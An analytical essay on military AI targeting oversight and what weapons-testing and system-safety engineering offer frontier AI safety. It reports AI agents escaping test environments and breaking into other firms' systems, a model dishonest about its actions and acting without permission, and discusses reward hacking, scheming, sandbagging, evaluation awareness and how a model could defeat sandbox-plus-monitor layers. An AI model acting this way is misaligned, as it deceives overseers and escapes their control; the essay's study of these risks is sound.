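In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief AI officer, described a network of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction. He said it would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV. Hegseth's January strategy had already called for agents to help with everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

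Consider a tool of this kind that reads drone video, intercepted signals and intelligence reports, then gives an officer a ranked list of targets. The officer approves some of them and a missile crew fires. The tool could avoid senior review under Directive 3000.09 in either of two ways:

1. Officials could decide that it is not a weapon system, since it only gives advice. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so none of its rules on testing would apply.
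2. Officials could decide that it is part of a weapon system. The officer still selects each target, so the whole system would be semi-autonomous. The directive's ordinary testing rules would apply, but no senior official would have to approve it.

Counting targeting software as part of the weapon therefore closes only part of the gap. The 2023 version of the directive has rules for AI inside weapons, so NOTUS overstates the gap when it reports that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI. The gap is in software that influences the choice of target but leaves the decision to a person. A programme office might not know that such a tool contains a language model, a problem Wallin calls hidden AI.

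Humans may also review each target only briefly. NOTUS reported that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran. If ten teams had checked those targets around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. Planners probably examined many of them beforehand, so the actual time could be much longer.

During the same war, US forces struck a school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. NOTUS reports that the military had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. Neither NOTUS nor NDTV reports that an AI model proposed the target. But a model could easily pass on such an error, since an old record looks like a current one unless something contradicts it. An officer who saw only the label would probably approve the strike too. AI might also help catch such errors.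 Some targeting experts suggest automatic checks against public maps, which could flag a mismatch for a person to examine.

Testing the model alone would not show how safe such a tool is, because safety also depends on how many of its errors officers catch. If it proposes 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong, officers who catch 90 per cent of the errors will approve two wrong targets, while tired or hurried officers who catch 20 per cent will approve 16. Testers could measure how many errors officers catch by adding known false targets, including some based on outdated records, to their queue during exercises and counting how many they approve.

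In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill with rules for AI and autonomous weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that covered systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and that the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The operational test office would check performance against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. According to NOTUS, the bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would cover planning tools as well as weapons. But the bill does not describe what that judgment would involve. In summer 2026, its passage through Congress was uncertain, and the House version left more to the Pentagon's discretion.

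The Pentagon could act sooner through the new directive. Senior review of every tool that proposes targets would probably overwhelm the reviewers. A lighter rule would apply the directive's testing and monitoring requirements to any software that recommends specific targets for attack, whoever makes the final choice. It would also require programmes to report how often officers catch the software's mistakes when working at wartime pace.

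## What military reliability engineering offers frontier AI safety

Counting the false targets that officers approve tests reliability. People who work on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, ask how often a model fails at its task, and also whether it might pursue something its makers did not intend.

Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to repair a program until it passes a set of checks. An agent that botches one repair in 100 is unreliable in the ordinary sense, and a few hundred trials would give a rough estimate of its failure rate. Another agent might get a perfect score by rewriting the checks so that the broken program passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model can learn it when training rewards the result developers measured, which may differ from the result they wanted.

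Scheming is a more serious possibility. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI might hide its abilities and aims from its testers. Apollo reported in 2024 that frontier models could scheme in controlled settings.

Milder forms have already affected products. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The reasons, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, were that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. In several other incidents that year, AI agents broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems, according to Engadget's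 *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has studied accidents for about 40 years, argues in Communications of the ACM that reliability and safety are different properties and sometimes conflict. In her simplest example, a gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is safe in the desert and could kill someone in the mall. A chemical plant can likewise produce its chemicals without interruption while polluting its surroundings.

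Leveson says nearly all software accidents happen because the software follows unsafe requirements. Testing checks software against its requirements, so it cannot reveal that the requirements are wrong. The Patriot that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 fits this account, because its software correctly applied criteria that were too broad.

Leveson puts the point more strongly in *Engineering a Safer World*: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." A reliability specialist quotes and accepts this line in *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* but still thinks the two are correlated. Both can be right, since a weapon that often breaks down is usually more dangerous than one that doesn't.

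One of her arguments goes further than her evidence. She reports that in virtually every accident she examined, the system's risk assessment had ruled out the accident. But she was reading accident reports, which leave out systems with similar assessments that never had an accident. Her sample shows that such assessments can be badly wrong, but not how often they are.

Aerospace engineers created Leveson's field, system safety, in the 1950s for the American military's intercontinental missiles, according to MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, cites the explosions of several Atlas F missiles in their silos as one sign that engineers needed the new field. The Pentagon's Standard 882E takes a similar approach, in which engineers list hazards and preferably design them out. Frontier laboratories can therefore borrow methods for finding and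 removing hazards from military engineering, as well as methods for estimating failure rates.

Reward hacking fits Leveson's account well, since a badly chosen reward is a flawed requirement. Scheming fits less well. In her description, accidents usually happen because the person or program in control has a wrong picture of the situation, as when a weapon controller mistakes friendly troops for the enemy. A scheming model could have an accurate picture of the situation and of what its developers want, and still act against their wishes.

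Militaries already face that problem with people. A disloyal officer could perform perfectly in every drill, so militaries vet officers and require two of them to act together to launch a nuclear weapon.

### Which comparisons CNAS makes

Scharre drew his 2016 comparisons from nuclear plants, stock exchanges and submarines, but his idea of control, which is predicting a system's behaviour and correcting it, is close to what frontier safety researchers want. Wallin addressed his eight recommendations to the Pentagon, and the summary of his report contains no advice for AI laboratories. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, covers AI and catastrophic risk more broadly.

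Applying the Pentagon's testing practices to frontier laboratories is therefore an inference from CNAS's work on weapons, so each practice needs its own justification. The table compares the practices that seem to apply to them.

| Practice | The Pentagon | Frontier laboratories, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testers | Separate test organisations, and a director who reports to Congress | Mostly internal review, some outside testing, and offers to host embedded evaluators |
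| Acceptable risk set in advance | A matrix of severity and probability, but officials decide what to accept | Capability thresholds with required safeguards, which companies can rewrite |
| Realistic adversaries | People who play the enemy in operational tests | Red teams, including AI models that try to break out |
| Retesting after changes | "Appropriate" tests of each change | New reviews and revised reports |
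| Monitoring in use | A condition of fielding for weapons that need senior review | Monitoring in most settings at OpenAI |
| Safety cases | Mostly hazard analyses under Standard 882E | OpenAI began to introduce them in 2026 |

### Independence and limits set in advance

Developers have money and reputation at stake in their own tests, and they tend to look for the faults they already expect. Congress set up the Pentagon's operational test office for much the same reason. At OpenAI, a safety review decides whether a model advances to the next stage. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company also uses outside evaluators to test its safeguards.

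In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. ANI reported both promises in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

Apollo Research explains why such evaluators need to work inside the company. It is most concerned with subversion, in which a model undermines its developers' means of aligning and controlling it or its successors. It wants developers to be able to support four claims before they continue:

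1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company's own staff were using it.
4. Developers would detect reasoning that led towards subversion.

An outsider who can only send the model questions could examine the second claim. Examining the other three would require access to training data, logs of internal use and the company's monitoring tools.

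Embedded evaluators would still lack the protection that the Pentagon's chief tester gets from a legal duty to report to Congress. If the host company can end the arrangement or stop publication, an evaluator may hesitate to report bad news. A contract could guarantee access for a fixed period and the right to publish conclusions, with sensitive details removed.

Limits set in advance matter because stopping gets harder as a project goes on, and after months of training, managers will be tempted to read a borderline result generously. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two thresholds. Models with "High" capability in an area such as cyberattack or biological weapons need safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability also need them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase as vague as the "acceptable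 levels" in Directive 3000.09.

The framework also left the final decisions to OpenAI's leaders and let them change the requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI described the changes as stricter and had paused some training, so the thresholds did affect its actions. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a limit that a company can rewrite when it reaches it.

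Shared limits would be harder to move. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed common limits on capability that companies could pass only after proving they have adequate safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity scores, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's.

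### Adversaries, retesting and monitoring

Chatbots, like weapons, need to be tested against realistic adversaries, because criminals will search for their weak points. Laboratories also need to treat the model itself as a possible opponent. OpenAI tests whether teams of its strongest models can reach the internet, escape their test environments and contact agents the company has isolated them from.

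These exercises show whether the barriers hold, provided the model tries to get through them. A scheming model could find a gap and not report it. Anthropic took that possibility seriously in its 2024 sketches of safety arguments, which imagine developers who cannot rule out that a model underperforms on purpose in capability tests.

Retesting also applies to frontier AI because training changes the whole model, as it does with a drone's target classifier. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than a month earlier. The company caught the decline because it ran comparable tests on both. Blockport notes that under European rules, OpenAI reconsiders its model reports at least every six months and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities. With releases this frequent, the rule on further training matters far more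 than the six-month review.

Monitoring is easier for laboratories than for armies, because a laboratory can record every message and action of an AI agent. Monitoring also finds failures that testers did not think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work on one problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. An army could follow the same steps with the supervised patrols that Porter and colleagues proposed for weapons.

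Good monitoring depends partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it acts. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave it out without behaving any better. OpenAI therefore advises against letting automated graders see the chain of thought. Weapons testers have no equivalent problem, because a radar seeker doesn't learn to make its logs look safer.

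### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, according to *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They suit systems that no single test can show to be safe. A safety case for a drone might combine trials against decoys, proof that the software keeps the drone inside a boundary, and an analysis of how crews will use it. Reviewers can then see what evidence each conclusion depends on.

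Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments for AI into four kinds:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Controls around the model are strong enough to prevent one.
- The model could cause one but is trustworthy.
- Credible AI advisers judge the model safe, an argument for systems much more powerful than today's.

The first kind of argument is the easiest to make. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, once held that capability tests were enough because existing models could not cause harms such as an irreversible loss of human control. That argument weakens as models become more capable. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattack.

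On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

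The proposal asks developers to review training tasks for rewards that a model could exploit, contain the model, and keep tamper-proof records of its actions. A monitoring system would alert staff and automatically pause a run before it caused harm. The proposal also asks for written dissents, and for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the proposal covers reinforcement learning but not later use of the model inside or outside the company. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage, which narrows that gap.

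All three of those approvals come from inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff. He considers the proposal far better than current practice but doubts that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further. Writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, he argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might then carry on as before with official approval. He also objects that reviewing each model misses other dangers, such as the theft of a laboratory's research.

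A British military accident shows that this fear is realistic even for well-understood machines. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the work as paperwork. The fault was in how they prepared the case, which supports having independent reviewers who can reject one. For the most capable models, though, Westover objects that even diligent reviewers would not know what to look for.

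### When a clean test record proves little

The formula used to infer 99 per cent reliability from 299 trials without a failure assumes that a system behaves the same in tests and in use. That assumption may not hold for a frontier model, which, unlike a missile, may be able to detect when it is being tested.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied how well OpenAI's training methods reduce scheming. In one experimental training run, evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The researchers could count only recognition that the model wrote down in its reasoning, so the true figure may have been higher.

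Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real cases but always behaves well when it recognises a test. The table shows the probability that it gets through 299 trials without a failure.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20.6% | 9% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 100% | 100% |

If a model recognised 20.6 per cent of tests at random, the damage would be modest. About 237 of the 299 trials would still count, enough to support a claim of 98.7 per cent reliability. But recognition is unlikely to be random. Tests of misbehaviour need some temptation, such as a password left in an open file, and an unusually convenient password is a clue that somebody planted it.

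Suppose that only 62 of the 299 trials, about 21 per cent, contained a temptation, and that the model recognised exactly those 62 as tests. The other 237 trials would give no evidence about misbehaviour, because the model had no chance to misbehave in them. A model that misbehaves at every real opportunity could then have a perfect record, even over 2,995 trials of the same kind.

Testers can deal with distribution shift by adding the missing conditions, such as smoke, to their tests. If a model can recognise tests, each added test must also seem real, and more capable models are better at telling tests from real use.

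Something similar has happened with cars. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had installed software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Measurements on the road had exposed this. People wrote that software, and an investigator could find the relevant rule in the code, but nobody can yet read a frontier model's parameters that way.

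Evaluation awareness can also make models look worse in tests than they are in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so test scores can help a developer choose the safer of two models even when they don't give a trustworthy rate of misbehaviour for either.

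Laboratories can partly measure how often models recognise tests. OpenAI's September proposal would have developers track this rate and stop the work if it passes a set limit. That is sensible, but a low rate could mean either that the model doesn't notice the tests or that it notices them without saying so. Recorded tasks from real use make better tests than invented scenarios because they contain fewer clues that they are tests.

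### Protective layers that fail together

OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, much like the two locks on a bomb. Suppose a sandbox, a sealed environment for running a model, stops 99% of escape attempts, and a monitor catches 99% of the rest. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds unnoticed. But a capable model might wait until it had found a way past both, and then most of its attempts would succeed.

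*Beyond Normal Accidents*, a 2026 paper on MIT's system-safety site, recommends removing hazards instead of relying mainly on redundancy. Engineers can substitute safer materials, reduce complexity and add interlocks. After one of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI similarly cut its training systems off from the live internet. A physical or network barrier does not depend on the model's motives, although it can have flaws. The company also cannot keep a product offline once customers use it.

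### One discipline or two

The case for treating military and AI safety as one discipline starts with system safety, which has dealt with flawed requirements and unexpected interactions since the first intercontinental missiles. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety assurance at the University of York, see significant limitations in AI alignment researchers' safety cases and want those researchers to learn from older methods. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, says that laboratories should copy the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear plants and busy airports. Much of what went wrong at the laboratories in 2026, including gaps in internet restrictions, would be familiar to safety engineers.

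Amodei's position gives this view some support. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes him as writing of AI's risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small", and reads this as a claim that operational excellence and moderate caution are enough. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doesn't expect the same methods to work for much more capable ones.

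The case for two disciplines is that safety engineers study systems, such as valves, that behave the same whether or not anyone is inspecting them. Each new generation of models can also make old tests obsolete, whereas a missile's physics stays the same. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

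Clymer's four arguments help to locate the disagreement. Showing that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, or that controls would stop it, is engineering that weapons testers would recognise. Showing that a model is trustworthy although it could cause one requires predicting what it would do when nobody could stop it, and trials are weakest at that. People can reasonably see AI safety as a hard new application of weapons testing if they expect controls to keep pace with capabilities, or as a separate discipline if they expect laboratories to need the trustworthiness argument soon.

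Evidence from models that people can still contain is useful but limited on that question. OpenAI says it relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has broader access to the outside world. So by its own account, the company already depends partly on a model's trustworthiness when it releases a product.
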